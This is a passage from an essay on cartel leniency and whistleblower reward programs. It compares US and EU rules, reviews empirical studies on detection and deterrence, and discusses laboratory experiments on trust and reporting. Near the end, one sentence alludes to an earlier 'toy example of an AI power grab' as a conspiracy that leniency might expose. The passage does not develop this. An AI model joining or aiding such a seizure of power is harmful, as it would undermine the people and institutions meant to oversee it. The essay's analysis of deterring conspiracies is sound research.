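| Order of useful evidence after the immunity applicant | Cut in the fine | Trucks cartel |
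| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 30–50% | Volvo/Renault, 40% |
| Second | 20–30% | Daimler, 30% |
| Later | Up to 20% | Iveco, 10% |

Within each band, the size of the cut depends on how early the company submitted its evidence and how much that evidence added. A company that coerced others loses immunity but can still get one of these reductions. Leading the cartel does not disqualify a company from immunity or a reduction.

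Theory gives some support to both systems. Harrington's argument for giving later firms nothing fits the American policy, while Landeo and Spier's argument for offering them something when each member's evidence is weak fits the European one. Under the European bands, the second company pays 50–70% of the fine and the third pays 70–80%, close to the 60% and 85% in Landeo and Spier's best offer for a group of three.

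The American and EU systems differ less in practice than their written policies suggest, because a second company to come forward in the United States can also negotiate a smaller fine. But it can't look up the range of reductions in advance, and a guilty plea doesn't protect its managers from prison. The European Commission can fine companies but can't imprison anyone. Some EU countries can punish the individuals involved under their own laws, and a 2019 directive requires those countries to protect the cooperating staff of a company that applies for immunity, since managers who feared prosecution at home would have reason to stop their employer from applying.

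### Individuals who report without their employer

The sales director in the packaging example can report the cartel without waiting for the company. Under the American policy for individuals, the Justice Department promises not to charge a person who reports a cartel before any investigation has begun, if nobody else has reported it. The person must tell the whole truth and keep cooperating, and must not have coerced anyone or clearly led the cartel. The policy doesn't require individuals to compensate victims, and it sets no deadline for reporting after discovering the crime, so someone who joined a cartel five years ago can still qualify.

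A company that applies too late for Type A leniency can try for Type B, but an individual who applies too late has no second set of rules. The division will instead consider that person for immunity or an agreement not to prosecute, case by case.

An employee who reports alone also damages the employer's position, because the division has then received information from another source. The company can no longer get Type A leniency, and its other employees lose their automatic protection. The handbook chapter *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program* describes this friction between a company and its guilty employees as intentional. A board that wants to keep a cartel secret has to worry that its own staff, as well as its rivals, will report it. A sales director who hears that the legal department is asking questions might reasonably wonder whether a colleague has already reported the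 cartel.

This friction is limited because a company that reports first under Type A also protects its cooperating employees from prosecution. A guilty employee therefore has less to fear from the employer's confession than from a rival's, and may prefer to push the company to apply.

Until recently, an employee who reported alone also risked dismissal and got no financial reward. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 addressed the risk of dismissal by forbidding employers to punish workers for reporting criminal antitrust violations. It protects workers who took part in the crime unless they planned and initiated it.

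### Paying people who report cartels

On 8 July 2025, the Antitrust Division began offering rewards for tips that lead to the recovery of at least $1 million in criminal fines. The rewards range from 15% to 30% of the fines recovered (Justice Department, 2025).

The program works through the Postal Service because federal law already allows that agency to pay for information about crimes that affect it, while Congress had given the Antitrust Division no fund for such payments. The crime must therefore affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property. But according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *DOJ, USPS bring first charges under whistleblower program*, mailing documents connected with the cartel can be enough, and the harm "need not be material". A cartel that was run entirely through encrypted messages and did not affect what the Postal Service buys would presumably fall outside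 the program.

According to McDermott Will & Schulte, people who took part in the crime can collect a reward unless they coerced someone else or were clearly the leader. The program is therefore much closer to the proposals of Spagnolo and of Aubert and colleagues than most government reward schemes are, though it pays a much smaller share of the fines than Spagnolo had in mind.

The first award came on 29 January 2026 and arose from a scheme to rig online auctions of used cars. Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower in Bid Rigging Gets DOJ’s First $1 Million Reward* (2026) reports that the scheme began in 2015 between a California auction platform and a car wholesaler. EBLOCK, a Canadian company that runs auctions for dealers, inherited the scheme when it bought another auction company in November 2020. According to Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout*,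 EBLOCK learned that the company it had bought was involved in ongoing bid-rigging.

After an individual informed the authorities, EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine and improve its compliance. It did so under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps to the terms. The informant received $1 million, about 30% of the fine, which is the top of the range for rewards.

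If EBLOCK had tried to keep its staff quiet by matching that reward, paying four people would have cost it more than the fine. But nobody knew in advance how large the reward would be, and a cautious employee might have expected much less or nothing.

The case is weak evidence that rewards bring in guilty insiders. The department has kept the informant's identity confidential because the investigation is continuing, so outsiders can't tell whether this person took part in the scheme. Omeed Assefi, then a deputy head of the division, spoke of a "frenzy" of people coming forward, but that doesn't show how many were participants or how good their information was.

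### How much a participant can collect

Other American programs place much tighter limits on paying the guilty. In 2024 the department's Criminal Division began a pilot program covering foreign bribery, crimes involving financial institutions, domestic corporate corruption and some health care fraud. The tip had to lead to the forfeiture of more than $1 million, and anyone who had "meaningfully participated" in the crime was excluded. Foley & Lardner's *Understanding the Risk vs. Reward of Department of Justice’s Corporate Criminal Whistleblower* (2024) pointed out that the department did not define this phrase. Under the guidance, people with a minimal role could still qualify, but someone deciding whether to confess could hardly count on qualifying.

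The Justice Department's National Fraud Enforcement Division introduced the newest program on 20 October 2026. It offers $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges over health care fraud or fraud against certain government benefit programs (Justice Department, 2026). Most reward programs pay only after a case and any appeals are over, but this one pays around the time of the charges, so informants don't have to wait years. A tip that eventually produces a large penalty may earn a bigger reward under another program.

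The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) offers rewards only for information from people who "did not actively participate in the fraud". A hospice billing clerk who notices claims for patients who don't exist can collect a reward, but the manager who invented those patients can't, even though the manager could probably explain the fraud far better. The word "actively" leaves some cases unclear, such as a clerk who suspected the claims were false but processed them anyway.

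The program also depends on officials' discretion. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (2026) reported that President Trump described an uncapped payment of 1% of the money recovered and said he would settle competing claims himself. The written rules contain no such payment and leave the decisions to the department. In *The Joker’s Wild*, Baker (2026) criticizes the program as less effective and less transparent than existing programs. The conflicting descriptions are themselves a problem because informants have to rely on the promise before they are paid.

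The table compares what each American offer gives to someone who took part in the crime but neither led it nor coerced anyone.

| Offer | Freedom from prosecution | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual antitrust leniency | Yes, if first and before any investigation | None |
| Antitrust rewards | Not included | 15–30% of criminal fines |
| Criminal Division pilot | Not included | None, unless the person's role was minimal |
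| Fraud Division rewards | Not included | None for active participants |

A cartel participant can therefore collect up to 30% of the fines, but must separately qualify for leniency to get immunity. None of the leniency conditions excludes someone who is also seeking a reward, so the first person to report an unknown cartel could in principle get both. A participant who comes forward after an investigation has started might still earn a reward for new information, but would have to negotiate over prosecution.

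The amount also depends on who pays a fine. If the participant's own company gets leniency, it pays no fine, so the reward can come only from the other members' fines. If nobody pays at least $1 million, the participant gets no reward for confessing. Despite these gaps, this is the most generous of these offers to a guilty insider, but it covers only antitrust and related crimes with a link to the mail.

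## What cartel cases show about whether leniency works

In the week before Spain's leniency program opened in June 2008, cartel members queued outside the competition authority's offices, each hoping to be the first from its cartel to apply. Harrington and Chang (2015) mention the queue in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* and warn against measuring a program's success by its applications. The purpose of a program is to reduce the number of cartels, and confessions could rise either because the authority is catching more cartels or because more cartels exist.

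Nobody can tell whether leniency works just by counting cartels, because the successful ones stay hidden. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, road builders rigged virtually every contract from January 1999 to March 2005. They had a written agreement and compulsory weekly meetings, and any firm that broke ranks risked losing its supply of asphalt. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) estimates that the cartel raised prices by at least 45%. Yet the standard statistical tests often classify its bids as competitive, because the members tended to give each job to a firm that could do it cheaply, much as a real auction would. The paper cites studies that put the chance of detecting and convicting a cartel at around 10–20% a year, but researchers have to infer such figures largely from cartels that authorities caught.

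### Discoveries before and after a new program

Changes in the number of discoveries over time can still reveal something about the hidden cartels. Suppose that 20 cartels form each year, that the authority catches 10% of existing cartels each year, and that cartels never end otherwise. The total settles at 200 cartels, with 20 discoveries a year. The next table shows the number of discoveries after various changes (all the numbers are invented).

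| What changes | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries per year in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| The detection rate doubles | 40 | 20 |
| Half as many cartels form | 20 | 10 |
| Both of these | 40 | 10 |
| Twice as many cartels form | 20 | 40 |

Better detection causes a sudden jump in the number of cartels discovered, which fades as the authority works through the stock of old cartels. Discoveries stay below their original level only if fewer new cartels form. So a jump followed by a lasting drop below the starting point suggests that a program has improved both detection and deterrence.

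In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) built a model that makes this kind of prediction and tested it on every American cartel indictment and "information" (a criminal charge filed without a grand jury) from 1985 to 2005. The 1993 revision, which guaranteed leniency to qualifying early confessors, falls near the middle of that period. Miller's results are consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence after the revision. This is the best direct evidence that a leniency program has prevented cartels from forming.

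However, a lasting fall in discoveries indicates fewer cartels only if detection stays high. Discoveries would also fall if prosecutors came to rely on applicants and stopped looking for cartels themselves, or if cartels got better at hiding. The revision was also a single policy change in one country, and other things changed for American cartels around the same time, including the new leniency policy for individuals in 1994.

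Early European results were less encouraging. *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (Brenner, 2009) used cases from 1990 to 2003 and found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 program had made collusion harder. But the Commission didn't guarantee full immunity to the first firm to report an unknown cartel until February 2002, near the end of the study period. There was also little time to observe deterrence, because the cartels the Commission discovered had lasted about eight years on average. A typical cartel formed just after the 1996 program began would still have been running in 2003.

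### How long discovered cartels had lasted

Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, looked at how long cartels last instead of how many there are. Suppose some cartels are fragile and last two years, while others are sturdy and last ten. An effective leniency program breaks up the fragile ones almost at once. Most of the cartels left to discover are then sturdy, so the average lifespan of discovered cartels rises at first. It falls only later, once the program has shortened the lives of the sturdy ones too.

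A researcher who combines the two periods could therefore find no effect even if the program works. Zhou criticizes De (2010), an earlier study of the Commission's programs, for doing this, and objects that Brenner had no theoretical reason for treating the first three years as the short run. Zhou instead measures the short-run effect using cartels that already existed when the program began, and the long-run effect using cartels that formed afterwards.

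Among 126 cartels that the Commission discovered between 1985 and 2011, average lifespan rose sharply right after the 2002 reform, as the theory predicts. The evidence for the later fall is much thinner. Only five of the European cartels formed after the reform, so Zhou added American data, including 40 cartels formed after the 1993 revision. The combined results fit a rise followed by a fall.

Recent cartels tend to look short-lived in this kind of data regardless of the program's effect. A cartel that formed in 2005 can appear in a dataset ending in 2011 only if the authority caught it within about seven years, while one that formed in 1985 could have lasted 25. Unless the statistical method fully corrects for this, some of the apparent shortening comes from the cutoff date. The short-run rise in lifespans doesn't have this problem, so I put more weight on it. It shows that weak cartels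 broke up, but it is weak evidence of how many new ones the program deterred.

### Profits, mergers and ownership

Researchers can also use company accounts to test whether leniency works, without relying on cartels that were caught. A cartel raises prices above costs, so if leniency disrupts cartels, the gross margins of affected firms (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what they sell) should shrink. Governments introduced leniency at different times between 1990 and 2012, so Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019) could compare firms in countries that had adopted it with firms in countries that hadn't yet. Their paper, *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, found that margins fell where leniency was adopted. An earlier version of the study, *Busted! Now What?* (2014), also found that convictions rose.

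The fall in margins suggests that leniency ended some working cartels or stopped others from forming, because confessions from cartels that had already collapsed would have had little direct effect on prices. But governments that introduce leniency may toughen their competition laws in other ways at about the same time, and the comparison can't easily separate the effects.

Some firms seem to have turned to mergers as a legal substitute for collusion. Dong and colleagues found that firms merged more in response to leniency, and that these mergers harmed the businesses that bought from them. Two rivals that merge no longer need a secret agreement on prices, or need to trust each other to keep it.

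A firm can also weaken competition by buying a minority stake in a competitor. If it owns 20% of a rival, it bears a fifth of any profit the rival loses when the firm undercuts it, so it has less reason to compete hard. *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions* (Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues, 2022) studied 63 countries and found a large and immediate rise in purchases of minority stakes in domestic competitors after leniency began. The rise occurred only in countries whose programs observers considered effective, and purchases of stakes in foreign firms or non-competitors didn't change. A general boom in share-buying would not produce this pattern, so the pattern is good indirect evidence that leniency had made cartels harder to sustain.

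Some firms looked for ways around the law, but Dasgupta and Žaldokas found in *Anticollusion Enforcement* that firms also invested more and raised more money by issuing shares after leniency was introduced. They interpret this as preparation for real competition.

### Most confessions come late

Officials and lawyers often describe leniency as a race among cartel members to report first. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, checked this against 338 applications in European Commission cases decided between 1996 and 2014. Firms filed 54% of them after an investigation had opened. Within a cartel, the average gap between successive applications was about 32 weeks, and the median was about 16. Zhou also cites an estimate that 80–90% of applications in the United States came after an investigation had begun.

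Even the firms that applied before investigators found the cartel had often waited until it was over. Zhou told Harrington and Chang that, of 110 Commission cases from 1996 to 2012 in which a firm received leniency, in only 13 did the firm apply while the cartel was still operating. In the other 88%, the program helped the Commission punish a cartel that had already ended.

Confessions made after a cartel breaks up can still deter collusion, because firms that expect a former partner to confess also expect a larger penalty. But this works only if the authorities can still punish members after the conspiracy ends, as they can with a cartel but probably not with a successful coup.

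Guaranteed immunity seems to make firms report earlier. Until the guarantee took effect in February 2002, the Commission had received an application before opening its investigation in only 24% of the cartels it detected. That share nearly tripled afterwards. Zhou found that the reform made firms quicker to apply before an investigation but had no effect after one had begun, which makes sense because the guarantee was for firms that reported first and early.

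Opening an investigation into one cartel sped up leniency applications in *other* markets where some of the same firms were colluding, but not applications from members of the cartel under investigation. In cartels with overlapping membership, 78 of 176 applications came within six months of a raid on a related cartel. A raid may lead a company's lawyers to search the rest of the business, and the company's partners in other markets may guess that this is happening.

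### How leniency can produce more cartels

Late applications can also do harm by taking up staff time that could go to pursuing active cartels. Most models of leniency assume a fixed chance that a cartel will be detected without a report. Harrington and Chang let that chance vary with the authority's workload and find that a leniency program can then increase the number of cartels, even while attracting many applications.

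In one model, collusion breaks down when market conditions make cheating too tempting. Only members of collapsed cartels apply for leniency, and they race to report first. The authority accepts every application, and as its caseload grows, it becomes less likely to win cases in which it has no insider.

Suppose there are 100 cartels and 20 of them collapse in a given year. Without leniency, the authority discovers and investigates a fifth of all cartels, working or collapsed. With leniency, all 20 collapsed cartels come forward, and each of their cases takes half as much work as an ordinary one. Suppose also that the heavier workload cuts the authority's success rate in ordinary cases from 75% to 50%.

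| | Without leniency | With leniency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases against working cartels | 16 | 16 |
| Cases against collapsed cartels | 4 | 20 |
| Workload, measured in ordinary cases | 20 | 26 |
| Convictions of collapsed cartels | 3 | 20 |
| Working cartels shut down | 12 | 8 |
| Total convictions | 15 | 28 |

Convictions nearly double, so the program looks like a triumph, but the authority shuts down a third fewer working cartels.

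Leniency can also deter cartels from forming, because it raises a collapsed cartel's chance of conviction from 15% to 100%. If the cartel has two members and the fine is 100, each member's expected penalty after a collapse rises from 15 to 50, since one of them gets immunity. Whether this prevents enough new cartels to make up for the four that escape depends on how large the fine is compared with the profits of collusion.

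Harrington and Chang prove that leniency increases the number of cartels when penalties are low enough and a leniency case takes more than a certain fraction of the work of an ordinary case. That fraction is the share of cartels that the authority would have discovered and investigated anyway, which is a fifth in the example. There, the authority handles 4 collapsed cartels without leniency and 20 with it, so each leniency case must take no more than a fifth of the usual work to keep the total from rising. The result holds even if the authority picks the caseload that minimizes the number of cartels.

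Turning applicants away also has a drawback. An authority that rejects an application can't then prosecute that cartel successfully, so frequent rejections would tempt even functioning cartels to apply in the hope of being refused.

Both conditions are plausible. Harrington and Chang cite a 2007 account of a Commission cartel department with about 60 staff and a caseload of 50 cartels. A former chief economist there said leniency cases seemed to take as long as any others. As for penalties, the maximum fine in Chile was about $25 million per company when the authorities pursued a suspected cartel in a chicken market with annual sales of around $1 billion.

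The danger disappears if the authority can process applications quickly enough, because it then has more time for other cases. Leniency also reduces the number of cartels where there was very little enforcement before, since there are hardly any other cases for leniency applications to displace. That result requires full immunity for the first reporter, because firms that face almost no risk of detection would never apply for a partial discount.

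The effect of leniency can differ between industries. It makes a fragile cartel less attractive to its members, who know that the cartel will probably collapse and set off a race to report. Members of a very stable cartel worry mainly about ordinary detection, and if that becomes less likely, their cartel can last longer than it would have without the program. Leniency might likewise prolong a conspiracy by a small, close-knit group.

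Harrington and Chang show that leniency can increase collusion, but they don't measure how often it does. The fall in profit margins is evidence that it generally doesn't, because more collusion should have raised them, although the average could hide some countries where it did. Late confession is by far the best documented effect of leniency. The evidence that programs also shortened or prevented some cartels is indirect, but it comes from several kinds of data with different weaknesses, and it is strongest for programs that guarantee immunity. None of it gives a reliable figure for how many cartels the programs prevented.

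### The fall in applications after 2015

Most of this research uses data from before 2015, and leniency applications have since declined. The table uses yearly changes from *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends*. The OECD is an organization of mostly wealthy countries, but it also collects data from non-members. The figures exclude the United States. The last column compounds the yearly changes into an index, with 2015 set at 100.

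| Year | Change in applications | Approximate level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

Leniency applications recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, according to the OECD (2025). They lost part of that gain in 2024, when they were more than a third below their 2015 level.

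Reports from 2025 are more positive but cover few cases. Leniency applications started two of the Commission's three cartel cases that year and all three in the UK, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*. The Commission's director for cartels called the volume of applications "healthy", and the Canadian and Singaporean authorities both reported increases. But completed cases are a slow indicator because the Commission's investigations typically take years. Worldwide, leniency applicants started only 11% of enforcement actions in 2025, while complaints started 32% and authorities started 25% on their own initiative, according to the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026). The origin of another 29% was unknown.

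The evidence is mixed for one popular explanation of the decline, that the threat of private damages claims deters companies from applying. Leniency generally doesn't waive these damages, and more countries have made it easier for customers to claim them. The fall sped up in several places that had recently introduced such lawsuits, according to an OECD column published by Competition Policy International (2022). But applications fell just as steeply in the United States, where customers had been able to sue for decades. Damages also don't explain why applications roughly doubled between 2021 and 2023, unless the threat of lawsuits receded in those years.

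The spread of leniency programs may have made confessing harder. Of the 66 jurisdictions in the OECD's data, 61 now have a program, and ten introduced theirs in the past decade. A company in an international cartel may have to apply in many jurisdictions at once, under different rules, and one missed filing could leave it exposed to penalties. The OECD also mentions that cartels are growing more complex, which makes cooperation more expensive and its outcome less predictable.

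Weaker independent detection would be the most worrying cause of the fall in leniency applications. Cartel investigations fell by about a third from their peak early in the decade, which may have made firms less afraid of prosecution. In 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors at home, surprise inspections fell by 64% and applications by 46%. But the two don't always move together. In 2023, applications rose by 58% while inspections fell by 13%. Budget cuts don't seem to be responsible for the weaker detection, since the authorities' budgets have generally grown, but the extra money may have gone to reviewing mergers and studying new markets.

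The decline may also have come from record fines between 2016 and 2018, including those in the trucks cartel, which could have deterred firms from colluding and left fewer cartels to report. The OECD's data can't distinguish this from weaker detection, because both lead to fewer applications and fewer cases. Profit margins in industries prone to collusion could help to separate the two. As applications fell, margins should have fallen too if firms were deterred, but held steady or risen if cartels were escaping detection.

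## What laboratory experiments show about trust and reporting

In laboratory experiments, researchers can see every cartel, including those that the mock authority never catches. Students run imaginary firms for real money, and software records each agreement, betrayal and report. Researchers can also change the offer to defectors while keeping everything else the same, and test offers that no government has made.

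### Price-fixing with and without leniency

For *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues ran a price-fixing game with 390 students in Stockholm and Rome. Each student had one anonymous competitor and set a price from 0 to 12 every round. They earned 100 points each if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 each, the most they could make together, if both charged 9. But a student whose competitor charged 9 did best by charging 7, which earned 296 and left the competitor with 20.

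Each round began with a chance to discuss prices. If both players accepted, they counted as having formed a cartel. The software helped them settle on a price, but neither had to stick to it. Where the rules banned cartels, a member could report the cartel secretly before seeing the competitor's price, or openly after seeing it. An unreported cartel had a 10% chance of being detected each round, in which case each member lost 200 points. After every round, the pair had an 85% chance of playing another round together.

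Some students played without a ban. Others faced fines, which they had to pay even if they reported the cartel. Under leniency, a student who reported alone paid nothing, and if both reported, each paid half the fine. Under the reward rule, a student who reported alone also received the other member's fine.

| | No ban | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds in which a pair had a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
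| Chance per round that a pair without a cartel formed one | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Chance per round that a member reported a cartel | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price in cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Average price overall | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

Leniency cut the time that pairs spent in cartels by more than half compared with fines alone. Yet the overall price was about the same as with no ban on cartels, largely because the surviving cartels were steadier and charged more. They were clearly steadier than cartels formed when there was no ban, but the difference between leniency (37% undercutting) and fines alone (42%) could easily be due to chance.

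The average price of 7.02 also overstates how successful cartels were under leniency. Students who undercut their partners usually reported the cartel too, which ended it, so the price war that followed didn't count towards the cartel average. With fines alone, the cartel usually survived, so the price war did count. In the first round of a new partnership's cartel, prices were slightly lower under leniency than under fines alone.

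Bigoni and colleagues think cartels were more stable under leniency because students foresaw what they would lose by betraying a partner. About 70% of students who undercut the agreed price also secretly reported the cartel, and the pair then almost never formed another. Students who cheated after at least one round of successful collusion earned about 119 points a round afterwards under leniency, compared with 160 under fines alone. A student with a reliable partner therefore had more to lose by using the offer.

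This result may depend on the details of the game. *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs* (Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2008) found that leniency made surviving cartels less stable and lowered prices. Its student participants stayed in the same group of three throughout and could report only after seeing one another's prices.

With fines alone, 29% of students whose partner had cheated reported the cartel, although doing so lost them 200 points. The threat of such reports seems to have held cartels together, much as in Buccirossi and Spagnolo's bribery example. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report in Rome, the average cartel price fell from 5.03 to 3.55. The students probably weren't reporting for strategic reasons, though. In a version where everyone got a new partner each round, so that punishing a cheat could bring no later benefit, 32%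 of students whose partner had cheated still reported.

Another version, also in Rome, denied leniency to the ringleader, defined as the student who first asked to discuss prices. Attempts to form a cartel hardly changed, but undercutting fell from 47% to 23% and the average price rose from 3.93 to 4.84. A cartel of two is the worst case for such a rule, since in a larger group the followers could still race one another to report.

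### Rewards and sham conspiracies

Rewards lowered the average price to 3.97, which Bigoni and colleagues describe as the competitive level, although the exact competitive price was 3. Of the 120 cartels that formed, 118 ended with a report in their first round, and only one pair never reported.

The students who did form cartels mostly wanted to cheat their partners. They agreed on a high price, undercut it, reported the cartel and collected the fine. Pairs formed cartels that kept prices high for at least one round only 1.7% of the time under rewards, compared with 5.3% under leniency.

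Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) had already described such traps in *Blowing the Whistle*. Groups of three played a single round after up to ten minutes of free conversation. Leniency reduced the number of cartels, but when a reporter could also collect a share of the others' fines, more cartels formed than under fines alone. Bigoni and colleagues think rewards worked better in their own game partly because it was repeated, which gave students time to learn that an invitation to collude was probably a trap.

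A reward can therefore tempt people to recruit others into a crime in order to inform on them. The American antitrust program partly guards against this by excluding from leniency those who coerced others or clearly led the conspiracy.

No pair took turns reporting each other and collecting the reward, the abuse that worried Chen and Rey. But the software let partners exchange only proposed prices, so they would have struggled to arrange this.

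### Distrust when nobody is investigating

The 2012 results don't show whether leniency deterred students by making them fear the authority or each other. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2015), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, separated the two by running the game with a baseline detection rate of zero, so a cartel could come to light only if a member reported it.

They also calculated how much trust a cartel requires. Suppose two students agree to charge 9, a cheat would charge 7, and any cheating brings prices down to the competitive level for the rest of the match. If the partner is loyal, staying loyal earns an average of 1,200 points over the match, while cheating earns 863, which is 337 less. If the partner cheats, cheating too earns 151 more than staying loyal. Loyalty therefore earns more on average if the chance that the partner is loyal exceeds 151 ÷ (151 + 337), or 31%.

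Leniency raises this threshold, but fines alone don't change it. With a fine of 1,000, two cheats who both report pay 500 each, while a loyal victim pays the full 1,000. Cheating is then worth 651 more than being the victim, which raises the threshold to 66%.

The table shows how often students who weren't already in a cartel tried to form one. The last column applies the same calculation to each version of leniency.

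| Fine | Baseline detection per round | Attempts with fines only | Attempts with leniency | Trust needed under leniency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0% | 54% | 28% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 38% | 25% | 75% |
| 200 | 10% | 59% | 34% | 50% |

With no risk of detection, leniency roughly halved attempts to collude, from 54% to 28%. Raising the detection rate to 2% made little further difference to attempts under leniency, although it reduced the number of cartels that formed. The size of the fine had a larger effect. Across the three versions of leniency, students tried to collude less often when collusion required more trust.

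With no ban, the rate was a little under 78%. It fell to 54% with a fine that nobody enforced, perhaps because the instructions now described price-fixing as illegal. A fair test therefore compares the rate under leniency with 54%.

The main weakness is that each version of the game had only one session, with 32 students who kept switching partners. A few early betrayals could have made everyone in a session less trusting, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large drop.

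In Harrington's model, the fear that a partner will report first depends on someone fearing prosecution. The students had another reason to expect betrayal, because undercutting the price was profitable in itself. A student who undercut a partner without reporting immediately also gave that partner a chance to report for free. When leniency was available and the chance of detection was zero, all 20 students who undercut a partner also reported in secret. A plotter against a state usually has no equivalent of a price cut, so I expect distrust to be weaker in a plot that nobody is investigating.

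### Confessing to a one-time crime

Landeo and Spier left out the price war and tested a single crime. They paired 288 students from Boston-area universities, with 96 students under each offer. If both partners agreed to the crime, each gained between 200 and 1,600 tokens (29 to the dollar), which they kept whatever happened next. The partners then had 90 seconds to decide separately whether to report.

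The full fine was 900. If neither player reported, each had a 40% chance of paying it. If only one reported, the other had a 90% chance. The first to report paid 300 under strong leniency, 420 under mild leniency and 900 with no leniency, while the second to report always paid 900. Students practised five times and then played once for money.

| | No leniency | Mild leniency | Strong leniency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
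| Offenders who reported | 6% | 76% | 90% |
| Average time to decide | 16 seconds | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Offenders caught | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Average fine | 476 | 638 | 588 |
| Crimes deterred, predicted | 8% | 54% | 31% |
| Crimes deterred, observed | 27% | 17% | 19% |

Mild leniency produced the highest average fine. It drew fewer reports than strong leniency, but most people still confessed, and the smaller discount more than made up for the missing reports. When both partners report, they pay an average of 660 under the mild offer and 600 under the strong one.

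But the mild offer could work with only a little distrust. A student did better by reporting if the partner seemed more than 29% likely to report. In the toy example of an AI power grab, where the prize was much larger, the threshold was 95%. The 76% reporting rate is good evidence that slightly suspicious strangers will race to confess, but it is little evidence of what people would do if they had to be almost certain of betrayal before reporting became the better choice.

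Neither offer deterred more crime than having no leniency. The differences between the observed rates are small enough to be due to chance, but the rates show no sign of the predicted improvement. Landeo and Spier suggest that students overestimated their chances of reporting first. A student certain of reporting first would expect to pay 300 under strong leniency, less than the average of 360 for staying silent with no leniency, so the offer would make the crime cheaper. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment didn't measure what students believed about their chances.

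If it is right, leniency could be much better at exposing a conspiracy than at preventing one. Students might also become more realistic after seeing others betrayed, but a single paid round couldn't show that.

### Free conversation and larger groups

Real conspirators can chat, joke and reassure one another, but most of the experiments above did not allow this. In *The Leniency Rule Revisited*, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021) gave groups of three students playing firms a minute of free chat before each round after the first. The chat opened automatically and was legal unless the firms used it to fix prices. A fourth student played the authority, read the messages whenever a report or a random check triggered an investigation, and set the fines. This student earned more for agreeing with a competition lawyer who later judged the same messages.

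In this setting, leniency had no clear effect:

| | Fines only | Leniency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds with a cartel | 43% | 39% |
| Average price | 6.70 | 6.59 |
| Cartels that a member reported | 4 of 32 | 10 of 44 |
| Average length of a group's first cartel | 8.3 rounds | 7.1 rounds |

With 50 groups, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Leniency may have had a modest effect, and the differences in reports and cartel length were in the direction such an effect would produce. But the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in 2012, when leniency cut the time in cartels from 58% of rounds to 26%.

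Andres and colleagues blame the earlier designs, in which students had to vote to communicate and the vote itself was the crime. Anyone worried about a fine could avoid it only by not talking at all. The Potsdam students could keep talking legally, which may have helped them coordinate. Even in rounds that the lawyer considered free of cartels, prices averaged about 5.7, well above the competitive price of 3.

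Free conversation can't be the whole explanation, because leniency still reduced cartels when Apesteguia and colleagues let their groups talk. But those groups met only once, while the Potsdam groups stayed together for at least 25 rounds and had time to build trust. The Potsdam fines also depended on the profits made during the cartel, so a member betrayed at the start lost little, whereas in the 2012 game a betrayed member lost 200 points even in the first round.

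The Potsdam result also complicates the idea that larger groups are easier to break up. Landeo and Spier expect mild leniency to work better with more than two people, because a larger group would find it harder to coordinate on silence. But the Potsdam groups had three firms and rarely reported, so a third member evidently doesn't guarantee a race to report. Hamaguchi, Kawagoe and Shibata (2009) studied the effect of group size directly in *Group Size Effects on Cartel Formation and the Enforcement Power of Leniency Programs*. Their participants had to collude, so the experiment is more useful for judging how quickly leniency breaks up a cartel than whether people would start one.

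### Small stakes, strangers and loyalty

The sums in these games were tiny. In the 2012 experiment, a fine cost €1, and colluding perfectly for a match of average length earned about €2.70 more than competing. The finding on revenge is the most likely to depend on these low stakes, because few executives would accept a ruinous fine just to punish a rival. In the Rome sessions with fines only, 20% of students cheated by their partner reported the partner when doing so cost €1. When reporting cost €5, the rate was 13% with no baseline chance of detection and 3% with a 2% chance.

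It is less obvious that the race to confess depends on small stakes, since larger penalties also make it worse to confess second. The race seems to depend on how much people trust each other. Under leniency, 53% of students in Stockholm tried to form a cartel in their first round with a new partner, compared with 22% in Rome. In the World Values Survey of 1999, 64% of Swedes and 32% of Italians agreed that people can be trusted. This may be a coincidence, since Rome had only one leniency session, but it fits the idea that leniency works through distrust.

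Both groups were students who didn't know who their partners were. Conspirators who have known each other for years should find it easier to stay silent under a mild offer, and the Potsdam groups suggest that even a couple of hours together can help. The effect of strong leniency should depend less on how well the conspirators know each other.

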